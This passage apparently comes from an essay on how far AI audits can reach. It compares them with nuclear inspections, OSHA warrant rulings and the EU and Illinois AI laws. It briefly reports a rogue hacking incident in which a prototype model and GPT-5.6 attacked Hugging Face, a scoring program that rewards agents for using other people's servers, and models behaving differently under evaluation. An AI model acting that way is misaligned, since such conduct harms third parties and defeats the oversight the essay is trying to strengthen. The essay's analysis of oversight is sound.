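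The United States set much firmer limits on inspection of its own facilities. As a nuclear-weapon state it didn't have to accept safeguards, but it has volunteered civilian facilities for inspection since the early years of the system, partly to reassure countries such as Germany and Japan that inspection wouldn't put their industries at a disadvantage. In the 1990s, the same worry led several countries with large nuclear industries to resist a stronger protocol that wouldn't apply to their American competitors, until President Clinton promised that the United States would apply it as fully as its treaty status allowed.

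The American protocol contains all the standard provisions, plus a national security exclusion that allows the government to refuse any inspection that would give the IAEA access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to places and information associated with them. The State Department claims "sole discretion" over when the exclusion applies. In 2002 the American ambassador to the IAEA, Kenneth Brill, said that his government would make "full and repeated use" of it, and that nobody could challenge or review its decisions. The government would also declare only activities to which it could give inspectors enough access for verification. An excluded activity may therefore never appear in the declaration, and a reader can't tell how much is missing.

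Linton Brooks, who ran the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, testified that the exclusion was for national security and not for avoiding inconvenience or paperwork. He may well have been right about how officials would use it, but outsiders cannot check. The older voluntary agreement has a similar exclusion. Hirsch counted only 18 inspections under that agreement between 1980 and 2004, although more than 250 facilities were eligible. The United States itself had requested every inspection since 1993.

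The exclusion does limited harm because nobody relies on the IAEA to find out whether the United States has nuclear weapons. The State Department presents American inspections largely as a way for the IAEA to develop methods it can use elsewhere. If an AI developer reserved the right to similar exclusions, it would weaken an audit much more, because outsiders don't already know whether its internal models and monitors are safe.

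### Iran, and how far a right of access goes

Iran has tested almost every part of this system. In 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for not cooperating with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to cooperate and to halt certain nuclear work, then imposed sanctions when it didn't. These measures didn't get the inspectors what they had asked for.

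In 2015 Iran and six other countries concluded a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The deal addressed a gap in the Additional Protocol, which sets no deadline for settling a dispute when a state says it can't give access. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors’ Access to Suspicious Sites*, a critical account by a Washington think tank, sets out the procedure for places that Iran hadn't declared:

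- For the first 14 days, the IAEA explains its concern and Iran tries to resolve it.
- If the IAEA still wants access, a Joint Commission of the deal's parties has seven days to decide what Iran must do. Five of its eight members are enough for a decision.
- Iran then has three days to comply.

The votes mattered as much as the deadlines, because the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together had exactly the five votes needed to overrule Iran, even if Russia and China sided with it. But as Carnegie Endowment (2015) noted, the Commission's job was to "advise" on the "necessary means" of resolving the IAEA's concerns, and those means didn't have to include a visit.

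The Bipartisan Policy Center objected that 24 days could become 54, because if Iran ignored the Commission, another 30 days of dispute resolution would follow before the matter reached the Security Council. It also objected to the requirement to give reasons, since inspectors often want to visit a place because they lack evidence about it, and intelligence services might stop passing on tips if the IAEA had to tell Iran why it was suspicious. Inspectors might also hesitate to pursue a weak lead when the only penalty for refusal could end the whole deal.

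President Obama replied that the delay would rarely matter, because inspectors were tracking uranium from the mine onward and would notice if some disappeared, and because nuclear material leaves traces that nobody can remove in a few weeks. His argument was strong for a large enrichment plant, particularly one that took its uranium from the declared supply. The Center's best reply was that Iran could buy material and equipment abroad, or could use the hidden site to design a weapon, which needs much less space and might leave no radioactive traces.

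Inspectors have never had a right to go anywhere at once under the ordinary rules, though the critics compared the deal with such a right. A wait of 24 or even 54 days was an improvement on an open-ended argument about access, and Iran's record in other disputes supports this. FDD (2026), a think tank that campaigns for a hard line on Iran, quotes a resolution of June 2025 in which the Board found that Iran had still not cooperated as required, despite "numerous opportunities" since 2019. The Board also accused Iran of "sanitizing locations", that is, cleaning them up before inspectors could examine them properly.

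Later that month Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. The dispute then shifted from places Iran had never declared to facilities inspectors already knew about. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on steps towards resuming inspections, but UN sanctions returned that month at the request of Britain, France and Germany. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran formally ended the arrangement after a critical Board resolution in November. The 2015 deal, with its timed procedure, is now defunct.

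The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in a war that began in February 2026. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes what followed. In June the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had refused to let inspectors into the bombed facilities or to update its reports on nuclear material. On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action by the Council, so the Council will probably do nothing.

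By mid-November, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA could not rule out a diversion of declared material. Before the June 2025 attacks, it had calculated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. The agency doesn't know where that uranium is now, or exactly where an enrichment plant at Isfahan is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attacks began.

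Iran makes a serious argument for refusing. In an official note published by IRIB News (2026), it maintains that it hasn't suspended its safeguards obligations, but that the agreement has no provisions for inspection in wartime. It adds that the United States, as a Board member, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that nobody can guarantee it wouldn't use the information to choose targets. This is an extreme form of the confidentiality objection. A locked room or a secured laptop wouldn't remove the risk, because it comes from people who are entitled to read the findings.

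Iran's argument explains why inspectors lack access, but it doesn't replace the evidence they would have gathered. The IAEA can't tell from a refusal whether Iran has diverted the uranium. An AI auditor in that position would have to report that she couldn't reach a conclusion, even if the developer had a good reason for keeping her out.

### From a state to a company

The Additional Protocol's declarations would transfer well to AI audits. Before a dispute arises, a developer could give its auditor a list of all its models, monitors, training environments and suppliers, with a brief description of each. The list would disclose few secrets but let the auditor notice what the developer had left out. The auditor could also apply the rule on functionally related places. In the coding-agent example, she could name the training environment as possibly related to the complaint and require an explanation.

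The two-hour rule would help an auditor who finds a lead while on the premises. When a researcher at OpenAI mentioned that the company had trained agents to work together, a right to examine connected components at short notice would have let the investigators ask for the training records before they left. An AI version would need to be broader than the nuclear one, because the agents were connected by how they had learned to behave, not by location.

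Graded access is useful too. If a developer won't show an auditor its scoring program, the auditor might accept scored transcripts instead, much as an inspector may take a soil sample next to a building he can't enter. But the protocol allows such substitutes only when a state is "unable" to provide access, which in Hirsch's reading means that access would conflict with the state's fundamental law. A developer that could substitute other evidence whenever it found access inconvenient would face a much looser condition than a state does.

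Inside a company, an auditor who explains why she wants to see a component may reveal which employee told her about it. Critics of the Iran deal had a similar worry about intelligence services. Those services could at least protect their sources by staying silent, but an engineer who has already spoken to an auditor can't withdraw what they said.

Material accounting transfers less well to AI. A zone's uranium has to be somewhere, so inspectors who find a shortage know that something has happened, even if they don't know what. But a developer can copy a model's weights without removing anything from the original. Its closest equivalent to countable material is computing capacity. If its chips could supply 100 million hours of computing in a month and its declared activities add up to 80 million, the auditor can ask about the other 20 million. Idle machines and failed runs will account for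 some of the difference, but the developer would find it hard to explain away a large hidden training run.

Tracking a developer's computing use would catch an undeclared model more easily than a badly designed one. A scoring program that rewards the coding agent for using other people's servers needs no more computing than one that penalises it, so tracking wouldn't reveal the fault. Similarly, a count of nuclear material wouldn't reveal the weapons design work that worried the Bipartisan Policy Center.

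Evidence can also disappear faster in an AI audit than in a nuclear inspection. Traces of uranium can remain after someone tries to clean a room, but a developer's software might automatically delete a log after a week. A 24-day procedure for settling disputes over access would therefore be too slow for an AI audit unless the developer had to preserve its records from the first day.

States have to consent to safeguards, but once they do, a treaty binds them, so the IAEA could keep demanding access to Iran's facilities long after Iran stopped wanting to give it. The METR and Redwood investigators had no such right at OpenAI. Voluntary AI audits are closer to the American arrangement, in which the inspected party offers some of its facilities and can refuse access to the rest. The American example also suggests how such audits might spread, since other countries were more willing to accept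 the burden of inspection once their strongest competitor had accepted part of it.

An auditor whom a developer turns away has no equivalent of the Security Council to support her. She can withdraw, and she can publish the refusal if her contract allows it. This may matter less than it seems, because the Council never managed to force Iran to open its sites and will probably not try in 2026. A company, however, is subject to a government that can fine it, seize its records or send officials into its offices. If that government is willing to act, a developer has much less power than a state to keep inspectors out.

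## How regulators and courts limit an inspection

Officials with the legal power to inspect a company also face limits. For almost fifty years, judges in the United States have argued over whether an inspector responding to an employee's complaint about one machine may also inspect the rest of the factory, a question close to the one AI auditors face. The inspectors work for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety rules. The companies base their objections on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable government searches.

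### Why an inspector needs a warrant

In September 1975 an OSHA inspector arrived at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained about the company. The inspector said that nobody had, and that Barlow's had turned up in the agency's selection process. Barlow then asked for a warrant. The inspector didn't have one, because the law he was enforcing let him enter without it, so Barlow refused to let him past the customer area.

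In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three that OSHA needs a warrant to inspect a workplace if the employer doesn't consent. The Court made the warrant fairly easy to get, since the agency doesn't have to meet the standard that applies to police looking for evidence of a crime. It can either offer specific evidence of an existing violation or show that it chose the workplace under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the type of industry and how often the agency wants to inspect it.

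The Court wanted a neutral official to approve the search because inspectors in the field would otherwise have "almost unbridled discretion" over when to search and whom. The owner also learns from the warrant what the inspector may look for and where the search has to stop.

There had been no complaint at Barlow's, so the Court didn't have to decide how much of a workplace an inspector may see after a complaint. The federal appeals courts took up that question and reached different answers. Each covers one region of the country and doesn't have to follow the others.

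### One complaint or the whole plant

In early 1978, two employees of a factory in Cairo, Illinois, complained to OSHA about hygiene hazards in the press department, sewer gas leaking from broken plumbing in the rest rooms, unsanitary eating areas, and inadequate fire escapes near the production line. OSHA got a warrant to inspect the entire factory. In *Burkart Randall Division of Textron, Inc. v. Marshall* (1980), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, upheld the warrant. Judge Sprecher held that a complaint generally justifies inspecting the whole workplace, except in extraordinary circumstances.

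Sprecher thought it would be strange to let OSHA see less of a factory it had reason to suspect than of one it had picked under a neutral plan, which it could already inspect in full. He also worried that an employer could show the inspector a "sanitized" area and conceal violations elsewhere. Employees usually know only part of a workplace, so their complaints are a poor guide to the extent of its hazards. One general inspection might also disrupt a business less than several limited ones.

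Judge Wood dissented. The official who issued the warrant had known nothing about the factory's layout. The press department might have been one small room or most of the building, and there might have been several buildings. Wood didn't see how anyone could judge a search of the whole place reasonable without knowing the layout. At most, he would have allowed OSHA to go beyond the press department to look at other rest rooms, eating areas and fire precautions. On sanitized areas, he pointed out that OSHA could inspect the rest of the factory at another time under a neutral plan.

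The third judge agreed with much of the dissent but thought these particular hazards were diffuse enough to justify a general search. So two of the three judges had doubts about the broad rule, and the same court soon narrowed it.

Pell (1983), in *Donovan v. Fall River Foundry Co., Inc.*, considered complaints about gas, dust, noise and fumes in four departments of a foundry. The departments took up 10,522 square feet of a building with more than 60,000. Floor-to-ceiling concrete walls separated them from the rest, and they had their own air, heating, electricity and water systems. Pell reasoned that the hazards could affect the rest of the foundry only by spreading there or occurring there separately. The walls made spreading unlikely, and since the complaints were about particular machines and furnaces, the same hazards would probably occur elsewhere only if the foundry had similar equipment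 there. In Pell's view, if OSHA wanted a general warrant, it should present some evidence that the hazards might exist outside the area of the complaint.

The earlier case was still correctly decided under this reasoning, because a factory probably has rest rooms and fire escapes throughout the building. Pell also approved of two rulings in which another appeals court had allowed inspections of entire workplaces after complaints about ventilation.

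The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, went further in protecting employers. In February 1988, an employee of Trinity Industries, which made tanks and pressure vessels near Cincinnati, complained about badly wired grinders, unsecured gas cylinders and oily floors. OSHA applied for a warrant to look into the complaint, and also for permission to inspect the whole plant if it met four conditions:

- Someone had made a reasonable complaint.
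- The industry had a high rate of injuries that cost working days.
- Nobody had carried out a complete safety inspection in the current year or the previous two.
- The plant's own rate of such injuries was at or above the national average.

The average was 4.2, and Trinity's rate turned out to be 13.6. OSHA inspected the whole plant and proposed penalties of almost $33,000.

In *Trinity Industries, Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1994), Judge Martin ruled that OSHA's plan for choosing workplaces to inspect in full was invalid. Three of the plan's conditions were objective, but the process started only when somebody complained. Inspectors may see everything under a neutral plan because nobody has picked the company in order to harass it, and a complaint doesn't guarantee that. OSHA argued that it couldn't abuse the rule because it couldn't file complaints itself.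 A concurring judge replied that an employee with a grudge could abuse it.

Martin said that in future OSHA should get a warrant limited to the complaint and review the company's injury records. If what it finds suggests that it needs to see more, it should apply for a second warrant. He added that he might have seen the case differently if the plant had been due for a full inspection anyway, or if the complaint had been about a hazard present throughout the workplace.

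In a later Seventh Circuit case, a company again argued that an inspection programme is not neutral if a complaint triggers it (opinion on FindLaw). According to an Illinois State Bar Association summary, the court dismissed the appeal in October 2022 because the challenged order wasn't final, so it never decided whether the warrant was proper.

Martin's procedure seems better suited to an AI audit, provided the second step is quick. Sprecher was right that a complaint is a reason to look harder, but only at the subject of the complaint, and a customer who complains about a coding agent might work for a competitor. Wood's reply about sanitized areas is less convincing here than in a factory, because a routine audit that reached the training environment a year later might find that the developer had replaced the environment and the model.

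### When records are enough to go further

The injury records were supposed to help an inspector decide whether to ask for a second warrant, but a case from Georgia shows that they may be of little use for this.

In February 2016, an employee at Mar-Jac Poultry, a chicken-processing plant, tried to repair an electrical panel with an uninsulated screwdriver. An electric arc burned his hand and face. Mar-Jac reported the accident the next day, as required. OSHA's inspectors arrived four days later and asked to inspect the whole plant, but Mar-Jac let them see only the site of the accident and the tools involved. It also gave them three years of injury logs.

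OSHA used the logs to ask for a warrant covering many other hazards. A magistrate judge issued it, held a hearing when Mar-Jac objected, and then recommended withdrawing it. The district court agreed. It would have allowed a narrower warrant for the electrical dangers, protective equipment, machine guards and record-keeping. OSHA appealed for five more hazards instead of applying again. In *USA v. Mar-Jac Poultry, Inc.* (2018), Judge Steele went through the evidence for each:

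| Hazard | What the logs showed, in a plant with 1,112 employees |
|---|---|
| Ergonomic (strain from movement or posture) | 25 cases, with no pattern in the part of the body or the department |
| Biological and chemical (two hazards) | 12 eye injuries: none in 2013, two in 2014, ten in 2015 |
| Workers struck by equipment | Six injuries in 2015 |
| Slips, trips and falls | Seven injuries in 2015 |

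Steele held that none of this created a reasonable suspicion of a violation. An injury may show that a hazard existed, but an employer can have a hazard without breaking a rule. The log entries were also very short. One read "irritation/left eye/water", which did not show what had caused the injury.

The ruling is defensible, but it puts inspectors in an awkward position. They need to see the plant to find out why an employee hurt his eye, but they can't do so until they have some idea of the cause. Steele also counted the eye injuries as twelve over three years, without discussing the rise from none to ten. The numbers are small, and the rise might be due to chance or a change in how the company kept its logs, but it still seems like something an inspector should be able to ask about.

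A concurring judge thought the case was close. OSHA had compared some of Mar-Jac's figures with industry averages at the hearing, and he suggested that the further a company's injuries exceed the average, the better its logs can support a suspicion. He voted against OSHA mainly because appeals courts defer to the lower court on such questions. The court marked the opinion "do not publish", which limits its weight as precedent.

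An AI auditor would find that kind of comparison harder. Thousands of factories record their injuries in the same format, but there are only a few frontier developers, and one developer's "flag" may be another's routine log entry. It would be better to make the records more informative. If each entry in an incident log had to name the components involved and the suspected cause, an auditor could use it to justify her next request. The district court's decision also suggests letting auditors check how such a log is kept, since the court would have let OSHA inspect Mar-Jac's record-keeping even though it kept the agency away from most of the hazards in the records.

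### Which records an inspector may read

Trinity had argued that OSHA should see only the injury records related to the complaint. Martin disagreed, even though he limited the physical search. He reasoned that it would be hard to tell which records were related, and that the law already required every employer to keep all of them and make them available for inspection. He quoted another court's view that handing over such records is "hardly equivalent" to a comprehensive inspection of the plant.

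Other files get much more protection. The warrant for the Fall River foundry covered all "records, files, papers" bearing on whether the workplace was safe, and OSHA seems to have thought this allowed it to search the administrative offices. Pell objected that very few complaints, if any, could justify "rummaging" through a company's entire files to find out what might be relevant. He wanted the documents to have some clear relevance to the complaint. He was also bothered that inspectors would search the offices themselves when they could ask the company to produce what they needed.

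The two rulings are compatible, and together they suggest an easy way to widen an AI audit. Whatever the complaint, every for-cause auditor could get the same standing set of records, such as a declaration of components modelled on the nuclear one and a log of serious incidents, and would need a reason to see anything else. The developer would know in advance what the set contained, so it could keep its training methods out. It could also leave out embarrassing facts, which is one more reason to let the auditor check how the developer compiles the records.

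Inspectors often saw more than the courts would have ordered, because employers rarely insisted on a warrant. According to the National Safety Council's *A Blow to OSHA Enforcement*, before the Mar-Jac ruling an inspector who noticed other hazards on site, or saw injuries in other parts of the plant in the logs, could usually make a limited inspection comprehensive with approval from the local OSHA office. Sometimes the office widened the inspection before the inspector set out. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OSHA court case shows limits on safety inspections* cites attorneys who said that most employers, unlike Mar-Jac, let inspectors look for violations beyond those tied to an accident. Howard Mavity, an attorney for employers, called the ruling a "game changer" and expected more companies to resist.

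### What happens to evidence found outside the limits

An inspector who is allowed to look at one thing will sometimes notice another. The Supreme Court addressed this in a case about fires, which Sprecher discusses in his opinion. Firefighters may enter a burning building without a warrant and stay for a reasonable time to find the cause. If they come back later, they need the kind of warrant OSHA gets. If they find signs of arson and want further access to gather evidence for a prosecution, they must meet the stricter standard for criminal searches. But they can use any evidence of arson they came across while properly looking for the cause.

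An investigator can use a chance discovery to ask for new authority, but she can't treat it as permission to keep searching for more of the same. An AI auditor testing the coding agent's monitor might notice that the support chatbot has shown one customer another customer's data. By the same rule, she could report this at once and use it to ask for access to the chatbot, but she couldn't start going through the chatbot's transcripts.

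The situation is different if the inspector meant to reach the second subject all along. In the Trinity case, OSHA was fairly open about using a complaint about grinders and gas cylinders as the first step towards a full inspection. The court objected to this, even though nobody had hidden anything from the official who issued the warrant. OSHA still needed a sufficient reason for the wider search.

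In the Trinity case, Martin also adopted another appeals court's rule on evidence from a search that went too far. OSHA may use such evidence to make an employer correct a danger, because workers shouldn't have to stay at risk because of an inspector's mistake, but it may use the evidence to punish past violations only if the inspectors relied on the warrant in good faith. OSHA met that condition because it had described its plan accurately and both the magistrate and the district court had upheld the warrant before the full inspection. The penalties therefore stood, even though the court had found the warrant too broad. The concurring judge warned that OSHA could not rely on good faith in the Sixth Circuit again.

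AI developers and auditors could borrow this distinction between repair and punishment. An auditor who discovers a serious fault outside the audit's scope could have a duty to tell the developer, and the developer could have a duty to fix it, even if the contract kept the fault out of the public report. A developer might accept a wider scope on those terms, because an accidental discovery would do it less harm. But customers would not learn about the fault, even if it had already harmed them, so the arrangement would be hard to defend for faults that had already caused damage outside the company.

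### Shared equipment and outside suppliers

Pell's question about how a hazard could reach the rest of the foundry also applies to an AI developer, where a fault can spread through something that two systems share. The shared monitor in the coding-agent example is like a ventilation system, since a backlog of flags from the chatbot can delay the flags from the agent. The developer could keep the chatbot out of the audit by giving each product its own monitor and reviewers, much as the foundry's walls and separate utilities kept the complaint from extending to the other departments.

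A fault can also appear in a second system without spreading from the first. Suppose the developer used the same scoring program to train both the coding agent and the research model. The tests of location, dependence and connection would all exclude the research model. But if the program rewarded one model for using other people's servers, it may well have taught the other to do the same. Pell's approach would have covered this case, because he asked whether the foundry had duplicates of the machines in the complaint. An auditor can ask the developer where else it has used a suspect component, which will usually be a much smaller request than asking to see every model.

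A supplier is harder to inspect than the employer. The warrants in these cases covered the employer's own premises, and the Fourth Amendment protects commercial premises generally. An inspector who suspected that a furnace was faulty because of its manufacturer would presumably need that company's consent or a separate warrant to inspect it. A private auditor can't get a warrant, so if the fault in the coding-agent example might lie with the hosting company's administrators, her access depends on what the developer and the hosting company have agreed. That access is best written into their contract before an incident, when the hosting company still wants the developer's business and has nothing to hide.

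### Who has to give a reason

Most of these rulings require OSHA to have a separate reason each time it extends an inspection. The reason can be fairly weak. Another complaint, a pattern in the injury records, a shared ventilation system or duplicate machines may be enough, but the original complaint by itself usually isn't. Sprecher's broad rule is the exception, and his own court later restricted it.

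Requiring suspicion before an inspection works well when signs of trouble are visible from outside, but badly when the only evidence is in the place the inspector can't enter. A misconfigured test environment might produce no complaint or log entry until an agent escapes from it. In workplace safety, neutral inspection plans fill this gap by letting OSHA inspect a whole plant without suspicion. Routine audits would have to fill it for AI developers.

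The requirement also delays inspections. Employees of the Fall River foundry complained in February 1980, and OSHA didn't inspect the four departments until after a court ruling in December 1982. At Trinity, the full inspection began more than a year after the complaint. The Supreme Court had expected fewer problems because it thought that most businesses would consent, and that OSHA could get a warrant without notifying the employer if it needed surprise. Delay does less harm in a factory than at an AI developer. Sprecher accepted complaints that were five and six months old because broken plumbing doesn't repair itself. An AI developer's logs might be gone within a week.

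None of these rulings binds a private auditor or a developer dealing with one, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government. A contract sets the private auditor's scope. It could let her follow any lead, or limit her to a single model even if she has good reasons to look further.

Charnock and colleagues propose a contract that shifts the burden of justification from the evaluators to the developer. The evaluators would get any additional information they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. It would be dangerous to give this right to a government agency that can inspect a company uninvited and penalize it. The rule makes more sense for an invited auditor, who can't fine anyone. The developer also already knows what is in the training environment, so it can explain a refusal more easily than the auditor can explain a suspicion about something she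 has never seen.

An auditor may be unable to check a developer's reason for refusing access. If the developer says its training records would expose a trade secret, she would have to read them to find out whether that was true. OSHA and an employer in the same position can go to a magistrate, who has no stake in the answer. An auditor and a developer have no such neutral party unless their contract names one.

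## What AI laws and government investigations put in scope

A private auditor can examine only what her contract allows, but a law can require a developer to answer questions or give an outsider access. By December 2026 the European Union had the widest such powers over frontier developers, under its AI Act, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, while California and New York rely on what developers disclose. Six American companies have signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating the industry, and California has sued OpenAI.

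| Instrument | Trigger | What it covers | Evidence | Who decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | The Commission wants to check compliance | A model provider's compliance with the Act | Required documents and any other necessary information | European Commission | In force, first used in August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Article 91 answers are insufficient, or a model may pose a systemic risk | The model | Up to employee-level access, including weights and hosting infrastructure | AI Office, after consulting a board of member states | In force |
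| EU AI Act, Article 75a | Suspicion, a complaint or the AI Office's own initiative | Certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model | Records, staff, premises in the EU | AI Office, plus a judge where national law requires one | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | A signatory has a model with systemic risk | Evaluation of the model | What the developer gives the evaluator | Mostly the developer | Voluntary, in use |
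| Illinois SB 315 | Once a year | Compliance with the law, and the controls meant to ensure it | Reasonably necessary materials, unredacted | The law sets the subject; the developer hires the auditor | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Regular reporting | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use | The developer's own summaries | Mostly the developer | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Regular disclosure | How the developer manages severe risks | The developer's own documents | Mostly the developer | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
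| White House Accord | The company signed | Internal controls | What the company agrees to provide | Mostly the company | Signed, not binding |
| FTC probe | Not public | Several developers | Documents and testimony | FTC | Confirmed in September 2026 |
| California's suit against OpenAI | The break-in at Hugging Face | Testing, monitoring and public statements about safety | Subpoenas, then evidence exchanged in the lawsuit | Attorney general, then a court | Filed in November; allegations untested |

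### Does a power over "models" reach the monitors?

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and a system is a product built with a model. The developer in the coding-agent example provides both. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

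The European Commission can start by using Article 91 of the EU AI Act to request the documents the Act requires and "any additional information" it needs to judge compliance. Developers of powerful models have to assess and mitigate their risks, and monitors are one way to mitigate them, so the Commission can almost certainly ask how well a monitor works. It still relies on the developer for the answers, but an incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

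The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers don't settle the matter, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* provides for access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" through an API or other technical means, including source code. On a narrow reading, this is an audit of the disputed system alone.

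The detailed rules that took effect in August look much wider. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may extend to the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and "all levels of access granted to employees". Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. The developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

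A developer that wanted to keep its monitors out of scope could make two arguments. First, the same rules refer to access to the necessary "elements of the general-purpose AI model", and a monitor on a separate network is not obviously an element of the model. Second, Article 92 mentions safeguards separately, in letting the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal testing, internal safeguards and other procedures before it requests access to the model. Lawmakers may therefore have meant the Commission to discuss monitors but test only models. Detailed rules can't enlarge the Commission's powers, only specify how it uses them.

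The Commission would probably have the better case if it wanted to run the model with its monitor switched on, because a systemic risk depends on both the model and the monitor. It would have a weaker case for examining the review team under Article 92. In the coding-agent example, it could use an Article 91 request to learn that a flag went unreviewed for two days, but Article 92 would hardly let it question the people who left it unreviewed.

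The AI Office may be able to question the developer's staff by treating the coding agent as a system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* sets out a power, added by lawmakers in 2026, to enter business premises, copy records, ask staff for explanations and seal rooms during an inspection. The power applies to systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include the coding agent. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists exceptions, such as AI that police or border authorities use. The AI Office therefore has more power to enter premises and ask questions about a product than about the model inside it.

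The power to enter covers only premises in the EU, and OpenAI's main offices are in San Francisco. But the AI Office can order a company to explain its systems and to keep any data needed to assess compliance. If it came early enough, an order to keep data would preserve logs that the developer's software would otherwise delete after a week.

An American employer can insist that OSHA justify each extension of an inspection to a judge. A company in the EU has less protection. The AI Office can use its Article 75a powers before it opens a formal investigation, with or without a complaint. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive and may ask why the AI Office suspects the company. But the judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review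 whether the decision to inspect is lawful.

### Models that nobody sells

Internal models are harder to bring within the scope of AI laws than monitors are. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, this exclusion covers the research prototype that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, even though that model did more harm than most products.

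The Commission would have some ways around this. GPT-5.6 also took part in the attack, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes OpenAI distinguishing it from an "even more capable pre-release model". The Commission could open an inquiry into GPT-5.6 and ask what other models did in the same test. Once a model is on the market, the Commission can also ask about the model's earlier internal testing. The answers would help it judge the product, but they would come too late for anyone the model had harmed during testing.

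A developer could describe almost any unreleased model as a research model, even one that its engineers use every day to write software. It is unclear whether the Act's research exclusion covers such use. If it does, a company could keep its most capable model outside the Act's scope by not selling it.

### What the Commission asked in August

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had received them, so Mondaq's date of 29 August must be too late. In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients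 in an interview for dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

Many of the European Commission's requests to AI developers concerned copyright and training data. Its security questions covered much more than the model itself. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after public release.

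The Commission can use the question about evaluators to find out whether private audits are too narrow, without conducting its own audit. A developer that gave its assessors little access would now have to say so in writing to the Commission, which can fine it for a misleading answer. The question about monitoring, at least as Nemko Digital describes it, is less well targeted, because the July attack came out of unmonitored internal tests that had nothing to do with public release.

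According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. It would then not have to rely on developers' test results. But OpenAI's hundredfold comparison suggests that a model that behaves well in the Commission's environment might behave very differently in the developer's.

Developers can meet their duties under the Act by following its Code of Practice or by other means. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter commit, with some exceptions, to having independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. Because this commitment is to evaluate models, a developer could probably fulfil it without showing anyone its monitors. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June the AI Office was still asking experts how qualified and independent these evaluators need to be.

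For its own evaluations, the Commission has to consider any contracts an expert has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against all four assessors that OpenAI named in November, unless the Commission decides that such contracts don't compromise them. It may have to decide that, because so few auditors are available.

### Illinois and the company's own rules

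In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, every large frontier developer must hire an auditor once a year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the law's definition, whichever is later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor must get whatever materials are reasonably necessary, including unredacted ones, and that the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

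The auditor has to determine whether the developer has complied with the law and assess its internal controls for compliance, which is a narrower task than judging whether its models are safe. One of the developer's main duties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), is to write, publish and implement a framework. It must cover catastrophic risk, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the internal use of models, but the developer decides what to promise on each subject.

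Suppose the developer of the coding agent writes in its framework that a monitor covers all internal agents and that staff review every flag within an hour. To check these promises, the auditor needs the monitor's records of what it covered and the review team's records of when staff reviewed each flag. A two-day delay would plainly be a deviation, but if the developer writes only that it "uses appropriate monitoring", she has much less to check and the same delay may not count as one. The vague wording narrows the audit even if the developer gives her every document she requests.

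The claim test has this same weakness, but here the state has reduced it. A developer that left internal use out of its framework would violate the law, whereas under a purely voluntary scheme it could leave it out. The auditor also assesses internal controls and must recommend improvements if the developer falls short. But the developer updates its framework every year, so it could respond to a bad audit by promising less unless the state objects. A better rule would set a minimum standard for each subject, such as a deadline for reviewing a flag, and let developers promise more.

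The auditor reports a fairly coarse result. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that her report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and, if it hasn't, explain each deviation. A developer that met its one-hour promise most of the time might pass, and readers might then never learn about the two-day delay.

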